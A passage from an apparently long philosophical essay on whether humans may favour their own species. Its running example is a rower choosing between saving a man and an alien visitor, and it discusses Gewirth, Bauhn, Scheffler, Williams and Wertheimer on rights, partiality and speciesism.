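It is also uncertain whether a possible agent can ever take priority over a definite one. Beyleveld and Pattinson write that duties to a pregnant woman outweigh any duties concerning the fetus if they conflict. If that holds generally, the woman's finger comes before the chimpanzee's life. The needs calculus seems to give the opposite answer, and a more humane one, but it means denying help to someone who certainly has rights for the sake of a being that may have none. And if the rescuer may add risks together, three chimpanzees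 at 0.4 would outweigh one woman's life, by 120 to 100. Most people would reject that conclusion, though perhaps because they already prefer humans, which is the preference that needs justifying.

### Babies and humans with severe disabilities

A newborn holds a fraction of the generic rights under Gewirth's principle, and has a weaker claim to protection than an adult under precautionary reasoning. Those who defend the newborn's claim can add that a newborn, unlike a hen, will probably become an agent.

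Klaus Steigleder, another follower of Gewirth, argued that an agent who values agency must also give some value to the potential for it. Beyleveld replies that no agent is a merely potential agent, so an agent can deny that mere potential gives a being any status without contradicting anything she must think about herself. But he accepts potential as evidence that a being may already be an agent. The weakest such evidence is that the being belongs to a species some of whose members develop into agents.

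Species membership therefore counts in a species-neutral theory, but only as weak evidence that a being is an agent, and it would count equally for the visitor's offspring. A baby's prospect of becoming an agent does not suggest that it already is one, any more than an acorn's prospect of becoming an oak suggests that it is already an oak. Beyleveld suggests that a baby, if it were already an agent, would still be acquiring the means to show it. That may deserve some weight, but hardly enough to give a newborn the same standing as an adult.

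The rights of others also protect babies. Beyleveld gives the example of a woman who smokes while pregnant with a child she intends to raise. Her smoking may harm the agent that the fetus will become, whether or not the fetus has any status now. The same reasoning forbids injuring a baby, but it doesn't forbid killing one painlessly, since no later agent would then exist to be harmed. Painless killing has to be ruled out for other reasons, such as the distress it would cause adults or the cruelty it would encourage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons like these and notes that they are not for the baby's own sake, so if a baby can be wronged, they leave out the main objection to killing it.

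Most people with cognitive disabilities clearly choose and pursue purposes, so they hold the generic rights in full. The hard cases are the few people whose impairments are so severe that they show little sign of this. Someone who can neither speak nor control her movements may have a mind that nobody has managed to reach, and a precautionary rule that allows for this possibility will protect her better than one that assumes her carers have measured her abilities correctly. But where there is strong evidence that her impairment is as deep as it looks, precautionary reasoning gives her less than full protection, and she lacks the prospect of development that helps the baby.

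### Apes

An adult chimpanzee shows more evidence of agency than a newborn human does. Jowitt (2016), a legal scholar in Gewirth's tradition who studied under Beyleveld, concludes in *Monkey See, Monkey Sue?* that primates meet the conditions of agency that the PGC requires. The paper starts from two American lawsuits. In one, the Nonhuman Rights Project sought a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, for a chimpanzee named Tommy. In the other, the campaign group PETA claimed copyright for Naruto, an Indonesian macaque who had photographed himself with equipment that a photographer had left in a nature reserve.

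Jowitt's case depends on how much an agent must be able to do. *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings* (2021) defines a bare agent as one that can choose to act for an end it desires, beyond reflex or natural impulse. Many people who have watched chimpanzees would say that chimpanzees do this. Eugene Fahey, a New York judge who was uneasy about denying Tommy's claim, wrote of an animal who "thinks and plans and appreciates life as human beings do" (quoted in Jowitt, *On the Legal Status of Human Cerebral Organoids*, 2023). Naruto is a weaker example, because he may have pressed the shutter without knowing that he was taking a photograph.

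Beyleveld and Pattinson seem to require more for agency. They define agents as beings that choose their purposes, because only such beings can sensibly receive practical instructions about what they ought to do. By that standard, a chimpanzee that plans how to reach some fruit has shown only part of what agency requires. They also list non-human animals among the beings that apparently fall short of agency.

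Duties raise a related difficulty. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two to refuse habeas corpus to an elephant named Happy, partly because an elephant cannot bear legal duties. Jowitt answers that children have legal rights without bearing all the duties of adults. This is a good reply to the court, but it is weaker within Gewirth's theory, where the same agency that gives a being rights also obliges it to respect everyone else's. If chimpanzees are agents in the full sense, a chimpanzee that kills a rival has violated the rival's rights, which few people believe. Jowitt might say that the killer does not understand its duties, but then it may not understand enough to claim rights either.

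One can argue for apes' rights without settling this question. *Chimpanzee Rights* rejects four grounds on which courts have denied that chimpanzees are persons: species, contract, community and capacities. It concludes that if judges must class the chimpanzee Tommy as either a thing or a person, they should call him a person. But judges face that choice because the law has only two categories, and calling Tommy a person does not show that he holds every right that the man in the water holds.

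Jowitt argues in *Legal rights for animals* (2020) that any legal system must, as a matter of logic, give rights to animals that are agents. In *A constitutivist account of legal personality* (2026), he adds that legislators must recognise beings with moral standing as legal persons but may choose whether to recognise others. If he is right, legislators could be required to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person but free not to recognise a newborn, unless precaution or some other argument gave the newborn moral standing too.

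### All humans and only humans

Neither proportionality nor precaution gives full rights to all humans and only humans. Both give newborns and some severely disabled people less than the full set, and give the visitor the full set. If Jowitt is right about chimpanzees, they have the full set too.

Raising or lowering the threshold for agency does not separate all humans from other animals. If wanting something and moving to get it is enough, babies of a few months may qualify, but so will cats and dogs. If an agent must be able to reflect on its purposes and claim rights, apes and two-year-old children probably do not qualify. Other theories share this problem with Gewirth's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing account gives full moral status to babies and severely impaired humans without also giving it to most animals.

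This means the rights give only limited support to a preference for humans. When the rower saves a man instead of a hen, the ranking already supports her choice, so her preference adds nothing. If she has to choose between a newborn human and the visitor, the ranking favors the visitor, and a preference for humans would have to outweigh the visitor's stronger claim. Many people would save the baby anyway. They may be right, but they would need either a better account of what we owe to babies or a very strong form of partiality.

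The case of the man and the visitor is different because their rights are equal. Even if the rower is surer of the man's mind than of the visitor's, that does not weaken the visitor's claim. She has no direct access to either mind, and precautionary reasoning requires her to treat both as if they were certainly agents, as it would a machine that behaved like one. Only a case like this depends entirely on whether she may prefer the man because he is human.

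## Do universal rights leave room for any partiality?

The man and the visitor have equal rights, so the rower can justify saving the man for being human only if equal rights sometimes permit unequal treatment. Nearly everyone thinks they do within families. Parents feed their own children before other people's, and few would say this denies the other children's rights. In "Ethical Universalism and Particularism" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1988), Gewirth argued that the principle behind everyone's equal rights also justifies some loyalties to family, friends and country.

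Other philosophers see more of a conflict. *Levels Of Reasoning And Their Impact On Universalism And Particularism In Ethics* (Bauhn, 2023) defends Gewirth's position against critics such as Peter Singer, who finds few strong grounds for putting one's fellow citizens first. Nel Noddings, at the other extreme, bases ethics on caring relationships and denies that she is obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could do so only by abandoning people already in her care. Someone who agrees with her can still accept that the children have rights, but will think that protecting those rights is mainly other people's responsibility.

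Part of the trouble is the word "impartial". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, calling a consideration a "bias" already implies that it should have been left out. A mother who feeds her own child takes account of whose child he is, so her choice is not impartial in the broadest sense. Whether it is biased depends on whether she should have ignored that fact.

### From equal rights to a mother's preference

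Gewirth justifies acts in two steps: the PGC justifies associations and their rules, and those rules then justify particular acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a judge who sentences a murderer to life imprisonment. If she locked up a neighbour on her own initiative, she would violate his right to freedom. But as a judge, she applies the rules of a legal system that protects everyone's rights, so the murderer can't complain that she has violated the PGC, even though he never interfered with *her* freedom.

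A mother's preference for her son can have the same structure. Her right to freedom includes a right to join with others for shared purposes, such as starting a family. When she and her partner have a child, they take on commitments to each other and to him, including a duty of care that they do not have to other children. She gives him his supper because he is her son and looking after him is her job. Her duty to feed him does not depend on whether this does more good than feeding a stranger's child.

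The first level still limits the second. Gang members may also have joined freely and promised to put each other first, but their freedom to form a gang cannot justify a rule of robbing outsiders, who have the same rights as they do.

Bauhn adds a second route from universal rights to particular duties, one that does not start from anyone's choice. Some loyalties are necessary to protect rights, and his main example is a citizen's loyalty to a state that protects them. Rights to life and health give little protection without police and hospitals, which need people to work, pay taxes and sometimes fight. In the 1988 article, Gewirth wrote that concern for one's own state is justified, at least in the first instance, because it protects each citizen's freedom and basic well-being. He explicitly did not appeal to the greatest total utility, or even to equal protection of everyone's human rights.

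The state may put its citizens first in return. It must not violate the rights of foreigners, but it does not have to give them all the protection it gives its citizens. Like a citizen, a refugee at the border depends on the state for any effective rights, so the state may have to let her in, though it can refuse a terrorist who threatens its citizens' most basic rights.

Loyalty of this kind is conditional on the state's respect for rights. Communitarians such as Alasdair MacIntyre value a political community for sustaining traditions that give its members' lives meaning, but a state can sustain such traditions even if they disregard rights. On Gewirth's view, a citizen has no duty to support such a state merely because it is hers. Nor must she preserve a good state in its present form. Bauhn objects to how Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to hand over territory to Hitler in 1938,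 but not to the country's peaceful division in 1993.

The two routes leave out some familiar loyalties, such as loyalty to a brother, who is neither chosen nor an institution for protecting rights. Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, notes that children neither choose their relations with parents and siblings nor can resign from them. Gewirth can explain what parents owe a child, since they chose to bring the child into existence, but he cannot so easily explain what the child later owes them. He might say that closeness to relatives is good for people, because he counted a sense of belonging as part of additive well-being. That would permit some preference, but additive goods are the least necessary for action and could hardly outweigh a stranger's life. This gap matters for species partiality because people don't choose to be human either.

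### One meal and two children

Bauhn describes parents whose own child and another child are both starving, and who have enough food to keep only one alive. They may feed their own child, even though the other will die, but if the other child has the food, they may not take it to save their own.

In both cases, preferring her son means that he lives and the other child dies. Bauhn says that the case is about the limits of the duty to rescue. The other child has a positive right to help, which ends where helping would involve a comparable loss, and the death of the mother's own son is such a loss. The child also has a negative right to keep the food, and this right holds even when respecting it is terrible for the mother. It is hard to see how Bauhn entirely avoids relying on the distinction between killing and letting die, since he lets her allow a death that he forbids her to cause. But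 the limit on rescue explains why she may let the child die here and could not do so if she had food to spare.

Suppose her son has already eaten and only wants a second helping. The loss to him would be trivial, so she must give the food to the starving child.

Suppose instead that without the food, her son will go blind and the other child will die. Bauhn argued in his earlier work on rescue that nobody has to give up their sight to save a stranger. If a loss to her son counts in the same way as a loss to her, as it seems to when his life is at stake, she may save his sight and let the other child die. This treats blindness as a loss comparable to death, even though the difference between them is uncomfortably large.

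Everyday morality allows even more partiality. Scheffler describes three ways people take their duties to relatives and friends to be stronger than their duties to strangers. They expect to sacrifice more to help a brother than to help a stranger. If they can help only one of the two, they often think they should help the brother, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. More controversially, some people think they may harm a stranger, or violate his property rights, to get their brother something he badly needs, when it would be wrong to do the same for another stranger.

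Gewirth's theory can accept the first of these, and the second where the needs are of the same order, but it excludes the third. A starving mother might be entitled to take bread for her son from a well-stocked larder, because life is more necessary for action than property is. But then a passer-by could take it for him too, so the justification would not depend on partiality.

The limit on aid also makes much of what parents in rich countries do for their children hard to justify. The money for a daughter's year abroad might save somebody's life, and missing the year is not comparable to dying. Singer holds that no preference for fellow citizens can override the duty to make a crucial difference to someone in need when one can do so with little sacrifice, and Gewirth hardly differs from him on this point. But Gewirth gave states, rather than individual donors, the main responsibility for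 relieving poverty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still argued at the end of his life that wealthier nations owe help to poorer ones. Bauhn's *Universalist Rights and Particularist Duties* (2019) similarly combines comparable cost with an argument about fair shares in discussing which refugees a state must admit. Spreading the burden makes it more bearable for parents, but it does little for someone whose rights no state protects, which could well be the visitor's position.

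The mother's permission does not extend to the rower. If the rower saves the visitor, the man dies, but she loses no more than she would by saving him instead. His death is a comparable loss to her only if her relationship to him is something like a mother's to her son.

### One thought too many

Two levels of justification may seem absurdly roundabout when a mother is simply feeding her child. Bernard Williams made the classic version of this objection in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), which discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might argue that he may save her because it is permissible, in situations of this kind, to save one's wife. Williams objected that a man who reasoned like this would have "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. A mother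 who fed her son only after checking that universal rights allowed it would be open to the same objection.

Bauhn stresses that Gewirth's argument concerns what justifies an act, not what motivates it, so the mother can act from love without ever thinking about the PGC. The principle matters when somebody asks whether she acted rightly, or when love tempts her to do something she shouldn't. If she is about to take another child's food, for example, she should consider the principle first.

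Williams's concern went beyond what someone thinks in an emergency. He believed that deep attachments give people their reasons for living and are bound to clash with an impartial outlook sometimes. In his view, the mother can act from love without relying, even in the background, on a universal principle that permits it. Gewirth can agree that love is her reason for feeding her son, but not that it might outweigh other people's generic rights, because then she could take the food.

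The complaint is also persuasive partly because it involves a married couple. A wife might well be hurt to learn that her husband had consulted a principle before saving her. The man in the water is a stranger to the rower, so he would have no such reason to be hurt if she had wondered whether she was entitled to choose him over the visitor.

### What outsiders lose

Another objection is made on behalf of the people whom a special relationship leaves out. Scheffler calls it the distributive objection and imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no special ties and so have equal claims on one another. A and B then join a group whose members must give each other priority. C's claims on them are now weaker than before, but he still owes them as much as ever, so their claims on him are stronger than his on them.

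An invented example shows how much C could lose. A, B and C live on a remote shore, and each has a boat. In every emergency, two of them are in the water and the third can save only one. Each pair is in the water equally often. At first the rescuer always tosses a coin to decide whom to save. Then A and B agree to save each other whenever they can.

| In the water | Rescuer | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
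|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | Equal chances | Equal chances |
| A and C | B | Equal chances | B saves A |
| B and C | A | Equal chances | A saves B |

Before the agreement, anyone who fell in had a one in two chance of rescue. Afterwards, A and B each have a three in four chance and C has none, but the same number of people drown.

A and B presumably enjoy each other's company too. Those who press the objection think this makes matters worse, because A and B receive a second advantage when C already lacked the first. If A and B are also richer than C, the objection applies even if C forms a group with other poor people, since the rich would still direct their help towards each other.

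Defenders of special duties can reply that the two advantages are inseparable. Someone who would never put you before a stranger is not much of a friend, so if people may have friends, they must be free to commit to giving them some priority. Morality can hardly forbid friendship and family life, which are among the greatest goods people have.

Scheffler doubts that this would satisfy the objectors. They can accept that A and B have a strong interest in their relationship, but they argue that C's interests limit how much priority A and B may promise each other. They can add that a person's interest in favouring a friend may explain why she is permitted to do so, but not why she has a duty to. This second point is less of a problem for the rower, who would be content with a permission.

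Gewirth's limits partly answer the objection. C keeps all his negative rights, and if he alone is in the water, A and B must not leave him there. He can also make friends. If most people have somebody who will put them first, the gains and losses from partiality may roughly balance. In the boat example they do not balance, because C has nobody. Whenever he needs help, someone with a special claim needs it too, so he is never saved even though he keeps his rights to aid.

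Scheffler does not endorse the objection, but traces it to a belief in equality that people hold as firmly as their belief in special duties. He leaves the conflict between the two beliefs unresolved. The objection seems most serious when a group is rich and outsiders have few others to turn to, which would be true of a species that owned nearly all the boats but is not true of most families.

### Starting from attachments

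Gewirth starts from the rights everyone has and argues from them to forms of partiality such as a mother's love. The British philosopher John Cottingham starts from partiality instead in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, his 1997 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society.

Cottingham's main opponent is Thomas Nagel, who argued that anyone who takes up an impersonal standpoint will see that every life matters and that nobody matters more than anyone else. Cottingham imagines Gerard, a talentless football hooligan who lives for beer and kicking people's heads in, and asks why a detached observer should think the world much poorer for his death. William Godwin, an early champion of impartiality, would have rescued an archbishop from a fire before a chambermaid because he thought the archbishop was worth more. Cottingham argues that if Gerard's life has value, it comes from his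 own projects or his relationships with other people. On his view, value in general starts from people's commitments and spreads outwards, so it doesn't depend on an impartial observer's approval.

This argument may be a problem for Nagel, but it doesn't affect Gewirth's theory. For Gewirth, Gerard has generic rights because he acts for purposes, however unattractive they are, so his rights don't depend on an observer's judgment of how much he matters.

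In practice, Cottingham sets limits much like Gewirth's. Partiality must not violate duties or misuse what belongs to others. A businessman may make his nephew a director of the firm he built, but a pope may not make his nephew a cardinal, because the office is not the pope's to give. Cottingham is more relaxed about the advantages that families pass on. Parents who buy their children books and take them to the theatre know this will help them compete with other people's children, and he thinks a defender of partiality should simply admit it.

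Cottingham finds it harder to explain why outsiders have any claims at all. He concedes that he has no watertight argument for respecting everyone. Like Hume, he relies on ordinary human benevolence. He also relies on the idea that virtues support one another, so that someone who habitually uses strangers will not make a true friend. A concentration camp guard may go home to a family he seems to love, but Cottingham thinks the guard's feelings will inevitably be stunted, or missing altogether, compared with those of a virtuous person. Yet Cottingham also admits that he cannot rule out people who find meaning in their lives by oppressing others.

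This may be enough protection most of the time for humans who live among humans, but it is less reassuring for the visitor. Human benevolence may not extend so readily to a stranger with an unfamiliar body and no human relatives, and a person who was callous only towards visitors might be kind at home. Many devoted parents give little thought to how the animals they eat were treated. Gewirth's derivation would protect the visitor better, if it works. But Cottingham doesn't give the rower an obvious reason to choose the man either, since the partiality he defends grows out of people's existing commitments, and she has never met the man.

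### A test for any group

None of these philosophers offers a general test of when members of a group, such as a family, nation or species, may favour one another, but their arguments suggest four conditions.

1. The members have a relationship that gives them a reason to help each other in particular. It could be a commitment they have made, responsibility for someone they brought into existence, an attachment they actually feel, or a shared institution that protects their rights. Merely having some property in common is not enough.
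2. They do not violate outsiders' generic rights for the group's benefit.
3. They help outsiders who cannot help themselves, unless this would cost the members something comparable.
4. They accept that outsiders may favour their own on the same terms, and their general practice does not leave some outsiders with nobody to turn to.

Parents who feed their own children first normally meet the conditions. People born on a Tuesday fail the first condition, a gang that robs outsiders fails the second, and a rich country that turns away refugees it could easily admit fails the third. The agreement between A and B fails the fourth. This condition is more controversial than the others because Gewirth does not impose it and Scheffler only explains why somebody might.

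The members of a species could meet the last three conditions by behaving well, but they cannot meet the first that way. At first sight, sharing a species seems more like sharing a birthday than belonging to a family, and philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to anything more.

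## Is being human itself a reason to side with humans?

When someone asks the rower why she saved the man, she says only, "He's a human being." Most of the philosophers discussed so far would want a further reason. Bernard Williams thought that there might be no further reason and that her answer could still be a good one. He defended this view in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006.

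### Important to us

People who put humans first used to explain this by saying that humans had a special place in the universe, and Christians could add that God had chosen to become human rather than some other creature. Williams believed none of this. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reconstructs Williams's argument and defends it against critics.

Williams begins from the claim that ethics comes from human beings, so it is unsurprising that much of it is about them. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, or from which someone who cares more about humans is making a mistake. He argues that people who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more *to us*, not that they matter more absolutely, as critics suppose. When people hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, that fact alone is enough for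 them to send all the help they can.

Williams thinks that pointing to human language, literature and technology strengthens the answer less than it seems to. Insects do astonishing things too, and nobody can show from a neutral standpoint that poetry is better, since humans value poetry largely because it is theirs.

He makes the same point against philosophers who replace "human" with a list of qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. If those qualities count because people care about them, then being human counts too, because people also care about that. If the qualities are supposed to be better in themselves, these philosophers are again assuming a cosmic ranking, and must imagine the qualities "being cheered on by the universe".

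Some of this seems right, since every justification stops somewhere, and a mother who says "he's my son" does not need to add anything either. But Hettinger, in teaching notes on the essay, titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that people who think humans are *not* more important also judge from a human point of view. If there is no other point of view, that fact cannot favour one side. He also doubts that "because it is human" and "because it creates complex cultures" are equally good reasons. The second could also count in favour of an animal that had culture, so people can test whether they apply it consistently.

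The burning building example also supports less than Williams needs. It suggests that being human is enough reason to send the fire engines, but no one else in the example needs them. If people heard that the visitor was trapped inside, they would presumably send the engines for it as well. The rower has to choose between two beings who both deserve rescue, so "he's human" has to be a reason to save one rather than the other.

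The visitor has a point of view too. It can accept that humans matter more to humans, without thinking they are mistaken about the universe, and still ask why it should drown for that reason. The absence of a cosmic judge doesn't answer this question, because the visitor hasn't appealed to one. Gewirth doesn't either. He argues from within the rower's own point of view that she contradicts what she must think about herself if she denies the visitor's rights. Williams rejected Gewirth's argument too, but for a separate reason. He thought an agent's need for freedom did not commit her to respecting anyone else's.

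### The observer who feels everything

When Williams wrote about cosmic points of view, he was arguing against utilitarians such as Peter Singer, who sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Williams thought that being this observer would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who took the observer's view as a guide would want to annihilate the planet.

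Singer and Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who thinks humans may owe duties to radically enhanced beings, reply that the observer would also feel the world's happiness, and might well find that it outweighed the suffering. Grau thinks this misses the point, because a sane and decent observer who really felt every agony would find no consolation in feeling the pleasures as well. He compares this to Ivan's challenge in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Alyosha refuses to create a happy world that depends on torturing one small child.

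This defence does not quite work. It may show that nobody could bear to be the observer, but a judgement can be fair even if nobody could bear to feel all the suffering involved. A coroner can record two hundred deaths from a plane crash with equal care without grieving for each one. In any case, the rower only has to be fair to two strangers, which is well within human powers.

Savulescu also attacks Williams's theory of reasons. According to Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of feeling as motivations, and allows imagination to change them, so indifferent parents could often come to care through deliberation. He adds that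 even if some reasons are independent of what anyone cares about, a reason to care about humans could be one of them.

Grau is right that the dispute about reasons does not settle the dispute about humans. But on Williams's theory, if the rower felt no loyalty to humans and no amount of reflection would produce any, she would have no reason of this kind to choose the man.

### The comparison with racism

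Singer's main charge is that speciesism is wrong for the same reason as racism and sexism: each favours a group because of a characteristic that doesn't matter morally. On this argument, "he's human" is no more a reason to save a man before the visitor than "he's white" is a reason to save one drowning man before another.

Williams thought racism and the preference for humans worked differently. Racists have mostly discriminated without giving reasons or have offered false ones, such as claims about the intelligence of other races. People who put humans first say so openly, for instance when they talk about human rights, and don't feel that "it's a human being" needs further support. Savulescu answers that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, and humans could rationalise their own preference by claiming that only humans have souls.

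Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that a fact about people can be fundamental even if it might have been otherwise. This is a convincing reading of Williams, who admitted that the difference did not prove the human preference innocent. But it does not answer Savulescu's objection. A racist who gave up his false beliefs about intelligence and simply said that he preferred white people would be more honest, but the people he left to drown would have just as much reason to complain.

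Williams also pointed out that oppressed groups free themselves partly by speaking up, whereas other animals never will, and the only question about them is how humans should treat them. This difference between women and hens is real, but it doesn't apply to the visitor, which can speak for itself as well as any human.

Savulescu next objects that species is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and he cannot see why either should matter morally. Grau, following the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, replies that the everyday idea of a "human being" already carries moral meaning. It is not a biological term, and people had the idea long before anyone knew about chromosomes. The philosopher Roland Kipke similarly holds that we cannot see a human being without seeing a member of our own community,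 according to the blog of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics.

Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people now alive are made of silicon rather than carbon. He thinks nobody would much mind, and concludes that species cannot be what people care about. Grau concludes instead that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human beings, because the ordinary idea of a human being never depended on carbon.

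This answers the complaint about chromosomes well, but it is risky for anyone who wants to favour humans over the visitor. The silicon neighbours would presumably still count as human because they had grown up in human families, told jokes and buried their dead. A visitor who had lived in the rower's village for thirty years might come to count as human in much the same way. If the ordinary idea of a human can include the visitor, it doesn't mark the boundary of a species. If it excludes the visitor for having the wrong sort of body, the charge of arbitrariness returns. An idea can also be old and full of moral meaning and still do harm, as the ideas of "white" and "gentleman" did.

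Jeff McMahan objects on the basis of moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. Diamond's old observation that we do not eat our dead is awkward for this view. A corpse has no thoughts or feelings, so its own characteristics can hardly explain why eating it would be so much worse than eating a pig. Savulescu had claimed that people really value only minds, on the grounds that they let doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. Grau doubts that disconnecting a tube shows a lack of respect for the patient, and thinks Diamond's example shows that people value humanity apart from any mental capacity.

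McMahan concedes that a moral individualist will find our treatment of the dead hard to justify. He asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the practice. Diamond's side seems stronger here, since few people would give up burying their relatives to save a theory. But her example doesn't help the rower, because the dead are not competing with anyone. People who had talked to the visitor would probably also refuse to eat its body.

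Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that Singer and McMahan both misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his wider criticism of moral theory. Grau also traces the quarrel to a difference of temperament. Singer, Savulescu and McMahan will accept a conclusion that shocks most people if an argument leads to it, whereas Williams and Diamond are more inclined to doubt the argument. This difference explains much of the bad temper on both sides. Still, one can think the visitor deserves a better answer than "you're not one of us" without relying on a moral theory.

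The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock offers the rower a stronger defense. She thinks taking special care of people of one's own race isn't racist, but giving others less than one owes them because of their race is. On this view, the rower would do nothing wrong so long as she respected the visitor's rights. Cushing, in *Against “Humanism”* (2003), answers with the example of a white police officer who lets off harmless speeders if they are white and fines everybody else. None of the drivers has a right to be let off, so she gives nobody less than they are owed. Even so, Cushing thinks she deserves less praise than an officer who fines everyone.

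Many people would judge her more harshly than that, and the ferry case is uncomfortably similar. The visitor cannot demand that the rower save it first, just as a black driver cannot demand leniency, but both lose a benefit because of what they are. Unlike the rower, the officer holds a public post that requires her to treat drivers alike. Favouring one's own group in private life can look harmless, as when a Jewish donor supports a Jewish charity. But the donor's gift goes to people with a shared history, many of them in need, and other charities exist for everyone else, and it is not obvious that either point applies at the ferry.

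The comparison with racism therefore shows that sharing a biological category is not enough to justify partiality. It doesn't prove that all species partiality is wrong, just as it doesn't prove that all charity within a group is wrong. Williams's defenders can explain why "he's human" feels natural to say, but they haven't shown that it justifies saving the man rather than an equal of another species. In a story about alien rulers, Williams himself compared siding with humans to loyalty to a people or a culture, which is sometimes admirable and sometimes terrible.

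### Humanism without a ranking

In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya defends a view close to Williams's. He holds that being human is ethically relevant in itself, that humans give us a reason for concern that other animals do not, and that humans have some rights against us that other animals lack. One attraction of the view is that it includes people born with severe cognitive disabilities as equals, whereas Gewirth's followers struggle to give them full rights.

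Setiya makes two claims here, one about a special reason to care about humans and one about a special right. The reason could work like partiality and give the rower at the ferry some grounds for choosing the man. The right is stronger, because if the man had a right to her help that the visitor lacked, she would wrong him by saving the visitor. Perhaps she would wrong him only because she too is human, as a father wrongs his own child by feeding a neighbour's child instead. In that case, another visitor in another boat could have a similar duty to its own kind.

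But Setiya compares humans with other *animals*. Someone could accept both of his claims and still believe that being a person gives a non-human the same rights as a human. Gewirth's argument is compatible with this view, because it doesn't show that agency is the only source of rights. A humanist of this kind could protect newborn babies without weakening the visitor's rights, though the rower would then have no extra reason to leave the visitor behind.

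### The kind we belong to

Roger Wertheimer has been defending the moral importance of being human for about as long as Singer has been attacking it. In *Slandering Speciesism*, he complains that critics have never described the view correctly. He counts five versions of it in fourteen paragraphs of a single essay by Singer. In one, humans may ignore the interests of animals, and in another, being human is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the moral community.

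Wertheimer thinks that ordinary people hold the more modest belief that being human is *sufficient* for having our moral status, and that hardly anyone has thought it necessary. Audiences watching the cantina scene in *Star Wars* easily see the aliens at the bar as moral equals. A speciesist in his sense can also be a strict vegan, because the belief that all humans count doesn't imply that animals don't.

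This changes the comparison with racism. As Wertheimer defines speciesism, its racist counterpart is the belief that belonging to my race is enough to make someone my equal, though others may be my equals too. That belief is harmless. Racism becomes vicious when someone adds that people of other races deserve little concern. Wertheimer's reply succeeds, but only because he has removed the preference from the view he defends. The rower needs a reason to choose the man over an equal, and believing that all humans are his equals does not give him one.

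He also explains why being human should count at all. His argument has four steps.

1. A rational person acts on reasons that she is prepared to generalise. The golden rule, for example, tells her to treat others as she would have them treat her.
2. Such a rule is incomplete until she has decided who the "others" are. Since she starts from her own reasons, they must be others of some kind to which she herself belongs.
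3. The kind that tells her most about what she is, is her species. It shapes her body, her feelings, her sexual and social life and even how things look to her. To be red, for instance, is roughly to look red to a normal human in normal conditions.
4. She must therefore generalise her reasons to all humans.

On this account, other humans matter to a person because they are human too, not because they share some admirable quality. Wertheimer does not offer the argument as a proof, since a basic principle cannot follow from another principle.

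The rower could try to use it against Gewirth's claim that being an agent is enough to have the generic rights. She might answer that she always reasons as a human, not merely as an agent, and that her "others" are humans.

The third step is the weak point. In biology, species may well explain more than race does about what people are like, but a person's reasons need not depend on the category that explains most about her. A doctor can explain a patient's anaemia by her genes, but the patient wants treatment because she is tired. The rower objects to being pushed into the sea because she would drown and could no longer do anything she cares about. She would object just as much if she learned that she belonged to another species. Her reason seems to depend more on the fact that she acts for purposes than on her ancestry.

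Gewirth does not win the argument outright, however. His argument that agency is sufficient for the rights assumes that the visitor must claim them in the first place, and Wertheimer does not grant this. Wertheimer also did not intend his account to exclude the visitor. He writes that if humans ever deal with extraterrestrials who can make agreements and answer for what they do, humans will have to recognise that these beings have claims on them, "when and because they literally make such claims". The ability to make and answer a claim is very nearly what Gewirth means by agency. So both philosophers reach the same conclusion about the visitor, and Wertheimer needs a "species-neutral notion of persons" to reach it.

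If the visitors care about their infants and disabled relatives as humans do about theirs, Wertheimer holds that humans must treat those infants and relatives as equals too, even if they cannot make claims. His view is more generous than Gewirth's theory, which has trouble giving equal standing to babies of any species. But Wertheimer also doubts that humans owe civil rights to any primates until *some* of them learn to say "I promise" and mean it. Taken literally, this has the odd consequence that one unusually gifted group of chimpanzees might secure equal standing for chimpanzees who had learned nothing. He could avoid this by looking only at a species' normal adults, as he does with extraterrestrials, but then a single gifted chimpanzee would need some other protection.

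Wertheimer expects the equality to have limits. Two species with different senses, families and ideas of beauty could share only some rules, mostly about what they owe each other, and might never share a marriage law. But they could share a rule about whom to pull out of the water, so Wertheimer, the most careful defender of speciesism, gives the rower no permission to prefer the man.

### Does it help that nearly everyone agrees?

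Wertheimer argues that the popularity of speciesism counts in its favour because, other things being equal, what people think is evidence of what they ought to think. He says a belief held so widely deserves the benefit of the doubt until someone finds a good objection. Singer had argued that because no one had produced a plausible defence of speciesism in thirty years, it was increasingly likely that none existed. Wertheimer replies that by this standard Singer should give up utilitarianism, since philosophers have failed for two centuries to find a generally accepted justification for it.

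That is a fair point. But agreement is better evidence when the people who agree have no stake in the answer and have reached it independently. Here every respondent is human and stands to gain from a general policy of putting humans first. Wertheimer calls it flippant to say that the belief survives because it is convenient, and convenience certainly doesn't show that a belief is false, but it does make the number of believers weaker evidence that the belief is true.

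Wertheimer claims that nearly everyone accepts the equality of all humans, which is compatible with equality for the visitor. A preference for humans over nonhuman equals is a different attitude, and psychologists have begun to measure how common it is.

### What people choose

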